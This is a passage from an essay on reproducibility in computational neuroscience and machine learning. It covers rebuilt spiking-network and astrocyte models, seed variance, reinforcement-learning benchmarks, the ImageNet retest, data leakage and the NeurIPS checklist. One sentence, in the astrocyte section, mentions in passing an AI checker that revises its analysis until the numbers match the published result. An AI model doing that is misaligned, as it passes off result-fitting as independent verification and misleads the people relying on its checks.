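Other researchers can check a model by rerunning the original code or by rebuilding the model with new code written from the published description. Miłkowski, Hensel and Hohol (2018), in *Replicability or reproducibility?*, call rerunning "replicability" and rebuilding "reproducibility". The National Academies call rerunning "reproducibility" and have no exact term for rebuilding, which uses new code but usually no new observations. The terms "rerunning" and "rebuilding" are therefore clearer.

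A rerun fails if the code is missing, if it needs a version of a simulator or library that the new user doesn't have, or if the authors lost track of which script made which figure. A rebuild fails if the paper omits or misprints a detail needed to rebuild the model. A remedy for one kind of failure may therefore not fix the other. For example, archiving the exact software versions helps people rerun the code, but doesn't help somebody who has only the paper.

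Miłkowski and colleagues also think rerunning and rebuilding a model have different uses. Modellers distinguish verification, which is checking whether the program does what its description says, from validation, which is checking whether the model describes the brain well enough for its purpose. A rerun mostly helps with verification, for instance by exposing a number in a table that the code doesn't return. In psychology, direct replications also weed out flukes from small samples, but Miłkowski and colleagues say it makes no sense to call a simulation underpowered. A rebuild can uncover hidden assumptions, bugs and unexpected interactions, which matter for judging whether the mechanism produces the behaviour.

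They conclude that failed reruns are undesirable but that failed rebuilds threaten long-term progress. They warn that if nobody can rebuild anyone else's model, modelling will become something like alchemy, with every practitioner working alone.

Their remedy comes from philosophers who hold that a good explanation describes all and only the relevant parts of the mechanism behind a phenomenon. They argue that a paper should likewise contain everything a reader needs to rebuild and assess the model, and nothing else. They criticize Parr and Friston's paper on eye movements for devoting two sections to the equations of a general framework and then describing the simulation briefly, without quantitative detail.

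Which details are relevant depends on what the model is supposed to explain. Memory tasks affect how people move their eyes, but a modeller can leave them out if the model is meant to explain the basic kinds of eye movement. Modellers can't make that decision from a checklist, so they have to define the phenomenon precisely. Miłkowski and colleagues want the code and data needed for a rerun to be in a public repository rather than in the paper. They would not require authors to specify the exact computing platform, because a model that is sensitive to it is probably badly written.

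### A network that depended on its time step

In 2006 Izhikevich published a model network of 800 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and 200 inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. Signals between neurons took up to 20 milliseconds. Suppose the delays to neuron D are 9 milliseconds from A, 5 from B and 1 from C. If A, B and C fire at 0, 4 and 8 milliseconds, their signals all reach D at 9 milliseconds and make it fire. Izhikevich called neurons that reliably fire in such a sequence a polychronous group. He reported that the network developed 5,000 to 6,000 of these groups, and he linked them to attention and consciousness.

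Izhikevich had shared his code, which was unusual at the time. Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducing Polychronization*, made minor changes to get it to run and found 4,305 groups, so the rerun worked. They then rebuilt the model in NEST, a standard simulator, with the same connections, starting voltages and sequence of random inputs as the original, but found only five groups in ten runs.

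Much of the gap came from small differences in how the two programs handled synapses. The original strengthened or weakened a synapse according to the nearest pair of spikes, while NEST by default counted all pairs. The programs also delivered spikes at different ends of each time step and treated simultaneous spikes differently. After Pauli and colleagues removed these differences, the spikes matched for hours of simulated time and then diverged, because one program computed 0.04v² + 5v and the other (0.04v + 5)v. These are equal in algebra, but a computer rounds them differently, and the unstable calculation magnified the discrepancy. With the arithmetic in the same order, the programs produced the same spikes for the full five hours.

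An exact copy would reproduce any artefact in the original, so Pauli and colleagues tested what the result depended on. They first ran the copy 100 times with different random numbers. In 87 runs the network settled into a rhythm of about 60 cycles per second, and in the other 13 it settled into a rhythm of about 40, with fewer groups. Izhikevich had analysed only one run and had not reported the slower rhythm. Simulations can therefore have a sampling problem, which Miłkowski and colleagues overlook. When the rebuilt model generated its own random numbers, 14 runs were fast and 86 were slow. Pauli and colleagues did not establish why the proportions changed.

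They then changed one feature at a time.

| Change | Groups before | Groups after |
|---|---|---|
| Give each neuron its own random input, instead of forcing one random neuron to fire each millisecond | 1,500–2,700 | 291 |
| Let all pairs of spikes change a synapse, not just the nearest | 1,500–2,700 | 11 at most |
| Apply changes to synapses in full each second, carrying nothing over | 1,500–2,700 | 10,000 |
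| Drop a small constant that strengthened every synapse each second | 1,500–2,700 | 2,400 |
| Cut the longest delay from 20 to 5 milliseconds | 2,200 | 35,000 |
| Cut the time step from 1 to 0.1 milliseconds | 4,300 | 151 |
| Count chains of at least five neurons instead of seven | 4,305 | 27,116 |
| Count chains of at least ten neurons instead of seven | 4,305 | 608 |

The rows on delays and time steps use a corrected counting program. It finds about twice as many groups because errors made the original program miss some.

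The time step matters because a computer can't follow a voltage continuously. It calculates how fast the voltage is changing, moves forward a little, and repeats. Suppose a voltage falls at a rate per millisecond equal to its current value. After one millisecond, 37 percent of it should remain. Ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds give 35 percent, but a single step of one millisecond gives zero. A step of three milliseconds gives minus 200 percent, and the error grows with each further step. The original program used steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than usual, and its voltages sometimes reached about 1,000 millivolts, a level no real neuron reaches.

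The long step also forced every spike onto a one-millisecond grid, so spikes that should have arrived slightly apart arrived together. Pauli and colleagues tested the two problems separately. When they calculated the voltages accurately but kept the grid, the number of groups rose to 13,000. When they let spikes occur at any tenth of a millisecond, it fell to 151. The neurons' average firing rates hardly changed, so a modeller who checked only those would have missed the problem.

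The claim that such a network can form some polychronous groups held up, but the claim that it forms thousands did not. Most of the groups depended on the time step, which was purely an implementation detail. The result also depended on the random input and the rule for pairing spikes, but these are assumptions about how brain tissue behaves and so belong to the theory. It is even unclear whether the network forms more groups than a random one, since Pauli and colleagues got opposite answers depending on which synapses they made strong at random.

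Pauli and colleagues chose this model partly because its unusual numerical methods made it hard to rebuild, so this case can't show how common such problems are. They say that almost any study with published code would have worked as an example, and that their own earlier work doesn't meet the standards they recommend.

### Misprinted equations and missing values

*Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools* (Manninen, Aćimović and colleagues, 2018) describes attempts to rebuild 12 models. Three modelled chemical signalling inside neurons, and nine modelled astrocytes, either alone or together with neurons. Astrocytes are star-shaped cells that support neurons and respond to them. Manninen and colleagues recovered all the results they had selected from four models, most from another four, and none from the remaining four, whose papers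 had left out too much information.

Several of the successes required repairs. In a model of spontaneous calcium signals by Riera and colleagues, none of the important results appeared until Manninen and colleagues corrected an equation. With that correction and a different background input, all of them appeared. Correcting an equation and parameter values in a model by Nadkarni and Jung reproduced most of the published results. For a model by Dupont and colleagues, the team tried several calcium equations from the same authors' other papers until one gave most of the published results.

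In these cases the published equations were wrong and correcting them restored the behaviour, so there is no sign that the claim depended on a programming detail. But the team recognized the right equation partly because it gave the published result, which is the same weakness as an AI checker revising its analysis until the numbers match. The repaired model shows that some equation of this kind produces the behaviour, and probably that the original authors used it, but it isn't an independent test.

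Once they had working versions, Manninen and colleagues could compare models of the same process. A stronger dose of the signalling chemical glutamate produced more calcium in the astrocyte in a model by De Pittà and colleagues, but less in the repaired Dupont model. Each model had reproduced most of its published results, yet the two predict opposite changes in calcium, which an experimenter could measure.

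The team also looked for the code of ten spiking-network models and found it for three. Rerunning the code reproduced every result they tried for one model and most of the results for the other two. The main obstacle was differences between software versions. One program worked in NEST 2.2.1, but in version 2.8.0 it never produced the bursts of synchronized firing it was written to simulate. This failure could be serious, although Miłkowski and colleagues would call it minor. Either the new version broke the script or the bursts depended on some quirk of the old version, and only a rebuild or a careful investigation could show which.

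Rerunning a model took up to two days, while rebuilding one took from a few hours to more than two weeks. The models whose papers gave every parameter in the running text were reproduced most completely, probably because they were simpler.

### How much do papers leave out?

Miłkowski and colleagues checked 242 articles published in three prominent computational neuroscience journals between January 2016 and September 2018 and found that only 32 percent came with code. Promises to share code on request are often not kept. Since 2011, the journal *Science* has required authors to supply data and code on request. When Stodden and colleagues examined 204 of its computational papers, 24 supplied them directly. Of the other authors, 26 percent never answered when asked, and some of the rest replied evasively. Stodden and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the models could be rerun.

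Nobody has a comparable figure for rebuilding. Hensel (2020), in *Double trouble?*, guesses that 10 to 40 percent of models can be rebuilt and 20 to 60 percent can be rerun. Both guesses are based on very little evidence. For rebuilding, the evidence is mainly Manninen and colleagues' 12 models, which were not a random sample.

Hensel uses computational modelling to make a wider argument about experiments. Most explanations of the replication crisis concern false positives, but a true finding can also fail to recur because the report doesn't explain how to repeat the study. Large replication projects tend to hide this problem, because their teams ask the original authors for materials and missing details. One team set out to replicate nine brain-imaging studies but could attempt only five, partly because three of the original teams hadn't supplied the files marking which brain regions they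 had measured, or had supplied files that didn't match their papers. A success rate based on those five doesn't cover the studies that dropped out.

Hensel also cites surveys of what papers report. Brown and colleagues checked 1,083 psychology papers from 2010 against a list of the information a newcomer would need to repeat the study, and found that the papers reported about 30 percent of it. Carp examined 241 brain-imaging papers, and only about 28 percent said how many scanned participants the researchers had excluded. Hensel concludes that incomplete reporting may be a major cause of the crisis.

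The surveys show that reporting is poor, but not how many replications fail because of it. A replicator can often fill a gap by emailing the original researchers or making a sensible guess, and many checklist items may not affect the result. Researchers need some idea of what produces the effect to decide which items matter, so incomplete reporting is partly a theory problem.

### Why matching output doesn't confirm a mechanism

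Even if a rebuilt model matches the original perfectly and its simulated activity matches a recording, the brain may produce that activity in another way. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a small crustacean circuit that generates a rhythm for the stomach. They varied the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells, and found that widely different settings produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

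Different influences on a neuron can compensate for each other. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is excitation minus inhibition. A neuron with 10 units of excitation and 4 of inhibition fires 6 times a second, and so does one with 30 and 24. A modeller who tries only the first pair will perfectly match a real neuron that fires at this rate, and might conclude that real neurons have weak inhibition. But a drug that halves inhibition would raise the first neuron's rate to 8 and the second's to 18, so an experiment with the drug could tell them apart.

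More realistic models behave in much the same way. According to *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* (degeneracy is biologists' term for different structures doing the same job), model neurons with different internal settings can behave alike in one environment but respond quite differently when that environment changes. Modellers should therefore test a model under conditions they didn't use to build it.

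Prinz and colleagues also concluded that individual animals may differ considerably in the properties that control their circuits. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to challenge this, and questioned whether a large database of models can show how real circuits are built. The objection is reasonable, since a setting that works in a simulation may never occur in an animal. Even so, if many settings give the same rhythm, the rhythm alone can't show which one a particular animal has.

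Some modellers now build populations of models instead of looking for a single best one. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* describes a method that generates many models consistent with the times at which a neuron fired. The strengths of the simulated ion channels, the pores that carry current through the membrane, often differ several-fold between models. Experimenters have found similar variation in real neurons, but nobody has yet fully checked the method by comparing the models' channels with measurements from neurons that fire alike.

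### Does modelling supply the missing theory?

If psychology's problem is that its theories are too vague to imply anything, computational neuroscience seems to have the solution that advocates of formal modelling recommend. Meehl complained that psychologists rely on unwritten premises to get from a theory to its predictions. A simulation can't run if a step is missing, so every premise has to be somewhere in the code. Miłkowski and colleagues add that much scientific progress is conceptual, and that psychologists in the replication debate wrongly treat science as if it consisted only of experimental findings.

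The two astrocyte models support this view. Both make definite predictions about glutamate, so an experiment can show that at least one is wrong. Two verbal theories of how astrocytes "respond to" glutamate might have been too vague to conflict.

But a precise model can still be wrong. The polychronization network was fully explicit, yet most of its main result came from an unsuitable time step. Its code also multiplied certain changes in the synapses by 0.9 every second. Anyone could see this factor in the code, but no theory explained it, and Pauli and colleagues could find no biological reason for it. Replacing or removing this factor sharply increased the number of groups.

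The other objection is that a modeller with enough adjustable settings can fit almost any result. A model that could have been adjusted to match the opposite result equally well is no better tested than a vague verbal theory. Modellers can reduce this freedom by taking their settings from measurements. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann did this for a model of the circuitry under one square millimetre of sensory cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. They used the same simple equations for every neuron and took the cell numbers and connection probabilities from anatomical and physiological data.

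Where several settings still fit, modellers need a way to choose between them. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop about the Potjans–Diesmann model, describes a method presented by Alexandre René. Standard statistical criteria compare sets of equations and assume that researchers will refit them to every new dataset, so they are unsuitable for comparing settings of the same equations. René's method uses the mismatch between a model and the data to estimate how much the model's error would vary if somebody repeated the experiment. It rejects a model only if a rival would have a smaller error in almost every repetition. This is a sensible standard because it doesn't favour a model for matching features of one recording that wouldn't recur.

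Modelling therefore makes a theory definite enough to test, which is a gain over most of psychology. It doesn't make the theory true, and a modeller still has to work out which parts of the program are supposed to matter.

### Sharing all the code or reporting what matters

Manninen and colleagues cite Eglen and colleagues in support of publishing code with the article and letting reviewers run it. Miłkowski and colleagues warn that more code doesn't always lead to more scrutiny. In 2010 *The Journal of Neuroscience* stopped accepting supplementary material, by their account because reviewers kept asking for code and authors supplied so much of it that nobody could judge its quality.

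The two positions overlap, since Miłkowski and colleagues also want code in public repositories, and reviewers who can run a program still need a paper they can understand. They differ mainly on whether authors can tell which details are relevant, and Pauli and colleagues' experience counts against relying on selective reporting. Izhikevich could hardly have listed the treatment of simultaneous spikes as essential, since its importance emerged only when somebody rebuilt the model and got five groups. Similarly, Loewi couldn't have reported the frogs' season as important before anyone knew that it was. Without the original code, Pauli and colleagues would have had two conflicting results and no way to find out why they disagreed.

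The same case shows why shared code isn't enough. The program had been available from the start, and running it usually gave more than a thousand groups. Researchers who only rerun a program will reproduce its mistakes. It is sensible to publish a short paper that states the mechanism and every parameter, put the complete code in a repository, and rebuild some of the models that other people rely on. Pauli and colleagues also recommend that authors run their model with several sets of random numbers and at a finer time step before publishing. This takes far less work than a rebuild and would have exposed the biggest problem in this model.

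Most modellers still don't build on each other's work. Plesser and colleagues report that about half of the network models in a survey of two public collections were written in general-purpose languages such as MATLAB or C instead of for a standard simulator. Shared files also tend to mix the model with code for a particular experiment, its analysis and its graphs, which other researchers have to separate before they can reuse the model. Standard formats help, and *The NeuroML ecosystem for standardized multi-scale modeling in neuroscience* describes one that many simulators can now read. Miłkowski and colleagues had worried that new work wouldn't fit such standards, and this still happens. *A brain-constrained neural model of cognition and language with NEST* describes moving an older brain model into NEST, which required writing custom neuron and synapse models. Systems biologists, who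 model processes inside cells, have similar trouble. *Making Models That Matter* (2026) reports that their published models are still often difficult to reproduce or reuse, and that researchers haven't agreed on what makes a model reusable.

The Potjans–Diesmann model is the main exception. By March 2024, 233 peer-reviewed papers had cited it and 52 had used it. It is available in several languages, and the version for one standard tool takes fewer than 400 lines. Other groups have rebuilt it in different simulators and on SpiNNaker, a computer whose design imitates networks of neurons. The SpiNNaker team had to cut the machine's usual time step from 1 millisecond to 0.1 to get accurate results. A Brazilian group tried other types of neuron and found that giving each population its own type significantly changed the network's spontaneous activity, but making the neurons' firing partly random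 did not.

Diesmann co-wrote the workshop report, so its account of the model's success isn't independent. But the report also describes a failure of the model, which produces much less slow activity than real cortex does. When modellers linked many copies of the circuit, adapted to different areas of the monkey's visual cortex, they recovered much of the missing slow activity, which suggests that it comes from the connections between areas.

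## Machine learning: repeated runs, new test sets and general claims

Machine learning researchers run their experiments on computers, so another team can in principle repeat one by running the same code. Most papers propose a way of training a model, which is a program that learns from examples by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For instance, a model that classifies photographs trains on thousands of labelled pictures, and researchers then score it on a test set of pictures it hasn't trained on. A benchmark is a public dataset with an agreed test set and scoring rule. A typical paper reports that a new method beats the previous best score on one or more benchmarks.

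Machine learning papers usually make general claims, for example that method A is better than method B at recognizing objects, and they often give a reason, such as that A makes training more stable. The evidence is a handful of scores from a few training runs on a few fixed datasets. But the claim also covers training runs that nobody did and photographs that nobody tested, and a higher score doesn't show that the reason is right.

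### Is an exact rerun worth having?

In 2007, 16 machine learning researchers argued that their field could easily achieve reproducibility if authors shared all their code. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, replied that an exact rerun is the weakest possible check on a result. Drummond uses "reproducibility" and "replicability" roughly the other way round from the National Academies, reserving "reproducibility" for a different experiment that supports the same conclusion. In Drummond's view, scientists accept the idea that a result justifies, rather than the experiment or the result itself.

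The main example is the speed of light. In 1671 Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on whether the Earth was moving towards or away from Jupiter, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its effect on its moons. In 1729 James Bradley found changes in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light would explain, and this convinced most scientists. Repeating Rømer's observations exactly would have given the same times and would not have settled the dispute.

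Drummond is right that a quite different experiment can give stronger support than a rerun. But Bradley's observations of stars could support Rømer's idea about the speed of light only because the idea had definite consequences for both stars and moons. Few machine learning papers contain an idea that specific.

Drummond also thought that shared code would mainly help to catch fraud, and that fraud was too rare to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers. This underrates honest mistakes, which are much more common and often visible only in the code. *Reproducible Research* (R-bloggers, 2012), a reply to a later paper by Drummond, more or less agrees with all of the objections but still draws the opposite conclusion.

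### A winner that changes with the seed

Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so researchers fix the seed when they want a run to be repeatable.

Suppose a team trains two methods five times each, with a different seed each time, and measures the percentage of test photographs each model gets right.

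| Seed | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 | 93.6 | A |
| 2 | 93.2 | 94.0 | B |
| 3 | 94.6 | 93.3 | A |
| 4 | 93.5 | 94.3 | B |
| 5 | 94.1 | 93.3 | A |
| Average | 93.9 | 93.7 | A |

If the team uses only seed 2 and publishes its code, everyone who reruns the code will find B ahead by 0.8 points. The result is reproducible but probably wrong about which method is better. If the team invented B, it might also compare B's best run (94.3) with A's average and claim a 0.4-point lead.

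Even the averages are inconclusive. The scores for each method have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 95 percent confidence interval for A's advantage runs from about −0.5 to 0.9 points. If A really is 0.2 points better, the team would need about 100 runs of each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a real difference of one point, they would need only about six runs of each.

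In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) tested how often this happens with real models. They trained ten well-known image classifiers ten times on each of six datasets, changing only the seed. Because the result might depend on how carefully researchers tune each model, they ran the experiment twice, once with settings that earlier researchers had chosen for one family of models and once with every model tuned separately on every dataset.

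In both versions, the models' scores overlapped so much that the winner with one seed would often lose with another. The overlap was worst on the easiest datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, nearly every model makes very few errors, so small random differences can reorder the whole ranking. The order was more stable on the harder CIFAR-100. The ranking also changed a good deal from one dataset to another, which running more seeds on a single dataset would not reveal.

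One claim they revisited was that a modified version of the ResNet, a popular design, is better than the original. The modified version did better on average over the six datasets, but the original did better on CIFAR-10 and roughly tied on two others. This doesn't refute the claim, because their models had at most 101 layers, while those in the paper that made the claim had 110 to 1,001. But it does suggest that the claim should be limited to certain conditions.

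Bouthillier and colleagues say that a field learns by finding the conditions a result depends on. If a technique works on several image datasets and then fails on a similar one, the assumptions behind the conclusion were wrong or too vague. The technique may help only with small datasets or certain kinds of image. Similarly, the results of Loewi's frog experiments depended on the season.

The experiment took as much computing as training more than 7,000 models, which helps explain why authors rarely do this. It covered only image classification and left out other sources of chance, such as which images happen to be in the test set.

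### Reinforcement learning

The problem is more serious in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested four popular algorithms on simulated robots that earn reward mostly for moving forward, usually training each algorithm five times.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters" tested the effect of the random seed by training one algorithm, TRPO, ten times with identical settings except the seed, then splitting the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. This was one split for one robot, so it shows that five runs can be badly misleading but not how often they are.

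The choice of robot mattered too. The table gives the average reward for each algorithm.

| Simulated robot | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |

DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three robots, and TRPO did the reverse. An author could therefore make either algorithm look better by choosing the robot. Henderson and colleagues' explanation is that DDPG's random exploration causes sudden failures when a robot falls over easily. This small piece of theory predicts that DDPG should also do badly on other unstable robots.

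The reward can also be a poor measure. The swimming robot can earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without swimming properly, so anyone who looked only at the rewards might conclude that it was learning to swim.

Finally, they compared different programmers' versions of the same algorithm. With the same network and settings on HalfCheetah, three versions of TRPO earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. A paper that reports beating "TRPO" may therefore have beaten only a weak version. The published description didn't determine the algorithm's performance, just as the published account of Izhikevich's network left out the details that produced most of its groups. This is strong evidence against Drummond's view that exact records add little, because nobody could find out why the three versions differ without the code.

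*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a follow-up on choosing the number of runs, points out that every reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own paper. In December 2018 Joelle Pineau, one of Henderson's co-authors, presented a survey of 50 reinforcement learning papers from that year's main conferences. Ninety percent of the papers gave all the settings for the method they proposed, but only 60 percent did so for the methods they compared it with. Five percent used a significance test.

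### New photographs for an old benchmark

More training runs can't show whether a result depends on the test set. By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years improving their scores on two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and many suspected that they had tuned their models to the test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets to check this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

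They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photos from Flickr that were uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to choose the ones that showed the right object. They collected 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and tested a wide range of published models on them.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the new ImageNet scores closely followed a straight line:

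new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80 percent on the old test should score about 68.6 on the new one, and a model that scored 70 percent should score about 57.5. The gap between the two models grows from 10 points to about 11.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Chance couldn't explain it, because a test with 10,000 pictures is accurate to about one point. Tuning to the old test also seemed an unlikely explanation, because later models, which had benefited from more years of tuning, should have lost the most but lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues couldn't exclude a form of tuning that affected all models equally. They found direct evidence for the third explanation, that the new pictures were slightly harder.

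The evidence came from the selection frequency, the share of workers who picked a photograph as an example of its category. A clear picture of a dog might have a frequency of 1, and one of a dog half hidden behind a sofa might have 0.5. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
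|---|---|---|
| To match the old test's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Different ways of choosing the photographs moved the scores by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest modern networks tested. A statement such as "this model recognizes 80 percent of objects in photographs" therefore means little without a description of how the photographs were chosen.

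Even the version meant to match the old test was probably harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to a statistical bias in the matching. Each picture's selection frequency was estimated from a limited number of workers. Suppose a new picture that 60 percent of all workers would choose gets seven votes out of ten. The researchers would then match it with an old picture that 70 percent would choose. If the pool of new pictures contains many hard ones, most of these errors will be overestimates, and the new test will be harder than intended. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

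Unlike most psychologists who blame hidden differences for a failed replication, these researchers measured the difference and estimated how much of the failure it explained.

Large leads between models held up on the new ImageNet test, but small leads were much less reliable. The top model on the old test, with 82.9 percent, fell to third place on the new one, and the fourth-place model, with 82.5 percent, rose to first. Both scored 72.2 percent on the new test. A paper whose main result is a lead of 0.4 points has therefore shown very little, even though the benchmark ranks models well overall.

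### Leakage

A test set works only if the model has had no access to the answers. Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training, making its score too high. It is a particular danger when scientists in other fields use machine learning to make predictions about patients, countries or materials.

Suppose a hospital has five scans from each of 200 patients, and a researcher randomly puts 80 percent of the 1,000 scans in the training set and the rest in the test set. For about 99.8 percent of the test scans, the model has trained on at least one other scan of the same patient. It can score well by recognizing patients without learning anything about the disease, and it will then fail on new patients. The researcher should have split the data by patient instead of by scan.

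*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) identified reviews that had found data leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Both counts come from reviews that found problems, so they don't show what share of all machine-learning-based papers has leakage.

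Kapoor and Narayanan studied the prediction of civil wars in detail. For their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, they started with 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021 and kept the 15 that predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data. They checked the 12 that had shared complete code and data, and redid the analyses that contained errors. Political scientists had come to believe that complex machine learning models greatly outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After the corrections, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

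Repeating an experiment doesn't expose leakage. Rerunning the code or training with a new seed still gives an inflated score. In the hospital example, even a new random division of the scans would have the same flaw. To find it, someone has to read the code and know where the data came from. Kapoor and Narayanan could do this for 12 papers only because their authors had shared everything, which is another reason to want the material that Drummond thought unnecessary.

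Whether a procedure counts as leakage also depends on the claim. Dividing the scans at random is a fair test if the hospital only wants to interpret further scans of the same 200 patients, but not if the claim is about new patients. If a researcher never says which patients the model is for, they can't choose the right test, and reviewers can't tell whether the test is wrong.

Leakage has affected even prominent papers. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post on Kapoor and Narayanan's own blog, AI Snake Oil, describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anybody found the leakage. According to Lyon's *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan then worked in a team of 19 researchers that agreed on 32 recommended practices for preventing such errors.

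### The comparison with psychology

In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) compared the errors that worry machine learning researchers with those behind the replication crisis in social psychology and found many close parallels.

| | Social psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Small samples of people | A few training runs |
| Choices that depend on the results | Which outliers to drop, which measure to report | Which data to filter, how hard to tune each method |
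| What gets a paper published | A statistically significant effect | The best score on a benchmark |
| Narrow evidence for a broad claim | One group of students, a claim about "people" | One dataset, a claim about "reading comprehension" |
| Too much trust in a procedure | Random assignment and significance tests | A separate test set |

Uneven tuning works much like selective reporting. Researchers often spend weeks adjusting a new method but use default settings for the methods it is compared with. Several teams have found that most of the claimed advantage disappeared when they tuned the older methods equally well. For example, language models with a standard older design did about as well as supposedly better successors.

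The comparison also supports a version of the theory diagnosis, because Hullman and colleagues argue that claims in both psychology and machine learning are often impossible to refute. As Meehl complained, a psychologist's claim is hard to disprove if it predicts only that some difference exists. A machine learning paper that reports a score of 94 percent on an image benchmark describes an engineering product, and no new data can contradict a score on a fixed dataset. The paper would make a refutable claim if it said which population of photographs the score applies to, but benchmark builders rarely describe that population well enough for others to sample from it.

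Without theory, it is also hard to know what a high score means. On one popular benchmark of questions about pictures, a program can do surprisingly well by giving the most common answers without looking at the pictures. Image classifiers often rely on colour and texture instead of shape. These shortcuts raise the test score because they use real patterns in the data, but they fail when those patterns change.

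Two models can even get the same score for different reasons. Suppose one recognizes cows by their shape and the other by the green field behind them. They score equally well on a test set where most cows stand in fields, but only the first will recognize a cow on a beach. Similarly, Prinz and colleagues simulated a crustacean circuit and found that very different settings produced the same rhythm. To choose between the two cow models, researchers have to say which features should matter, and that requires some theory of what a cow is.

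Hullman and colleagues are persuasive about explanations and shortcuts, but less so about benchmark scores. They write that when researchers collected new samples to test such claims, the claims no longer held. In Recht and colleagues' experiment, that was true of the models' absolute scores but not of their ranking, which is what most papers are about. Some of the field's problems also have little to do with theory. For example, researchers can discover that the best model depends on the random seed by training the models a few more times.

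### Progress without much theory

However, machine learning has advanced very quickly with little theory of why its methods work. A shared benchmark removes many of the disputes that psychologists have about replication, because everyone uses the same data and scoring rule and anyone with enough computing power can test a rival's method. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers credit benchmarks with most of the field's major breakthroughs over fifty years.

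Recht and colleagues' results are good evidence that years of competition on the ImageNet test set produced real progress. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, scored 56.5 percent on the old test, and the best model they tested scored 82.9, a gain of 26.4 points. On the new pictures, the two models scored 44.0 and 72.2, a gain of 28.2 points.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why competition led to so little overfitting to the test pictures. Researchers may in effect pay attention only to clear improvements on the previous best, so they learn little about the quirks of those pictures. The models they try may also be similar to one another, which leaves fewer ways to fit the quirks by accident. The evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

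A method can also be useful when the theory offered for it is wrong. Batch normalization, introduced by Ioffe and Szegedy in 2015, rescales the signals inside a network during training. They said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Bouthillier and colleagues report that later work confirmed that the method helps train large networks, but that a 2018 study found the explanation was probably wrong. In those three years, researchers had used the method to build much deeper networks without waiting for a correct theory.

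This is a strong case against requiring theory before every useful claim, but it has limits. The retests covered two image benchmarks, and other kinds of test may be easier to exploit. If a language model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include the test questions and their answers. Benchmarks also measure prediction, so they are more useful to engineers than to scientists who want to know why wars start. Without an explanation of why a method works, researchers can't predict where it will fail. Batch normalization succeeded because many people tried it in many networks, which amounts to many conceptual replications, but most new methods are never tested that much.

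Hullman and colleagues agree that machine learning's problems may be easier to fix than psychology's, because its researchers often respond to a weakness by developing a method that overcomes it. They warn against each field borrowing the other's procedures and assuming that a significance test or a separate test set makes the work rigorous.

### Code and checklists

The field's main reform has been to make experiments easier to rerun. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced in 2019. The organizers encouraged authors to share the code for accepted papers, required them to fill in a checklist about their methods, and invited other people to try to reproduce accepted papers. Sharing code was optional.

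About 74 percent of the accepted papers came with code, up from less than half the year before. Volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to check 173 papers, about an eighth of those accepted, and some professors made this a course project. The checklist was less successful at changing habits. For 87 percent of submissions, researchers said they had clearly defined the statistics they reported, yet for 36 percent they said that error bars did not apply. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

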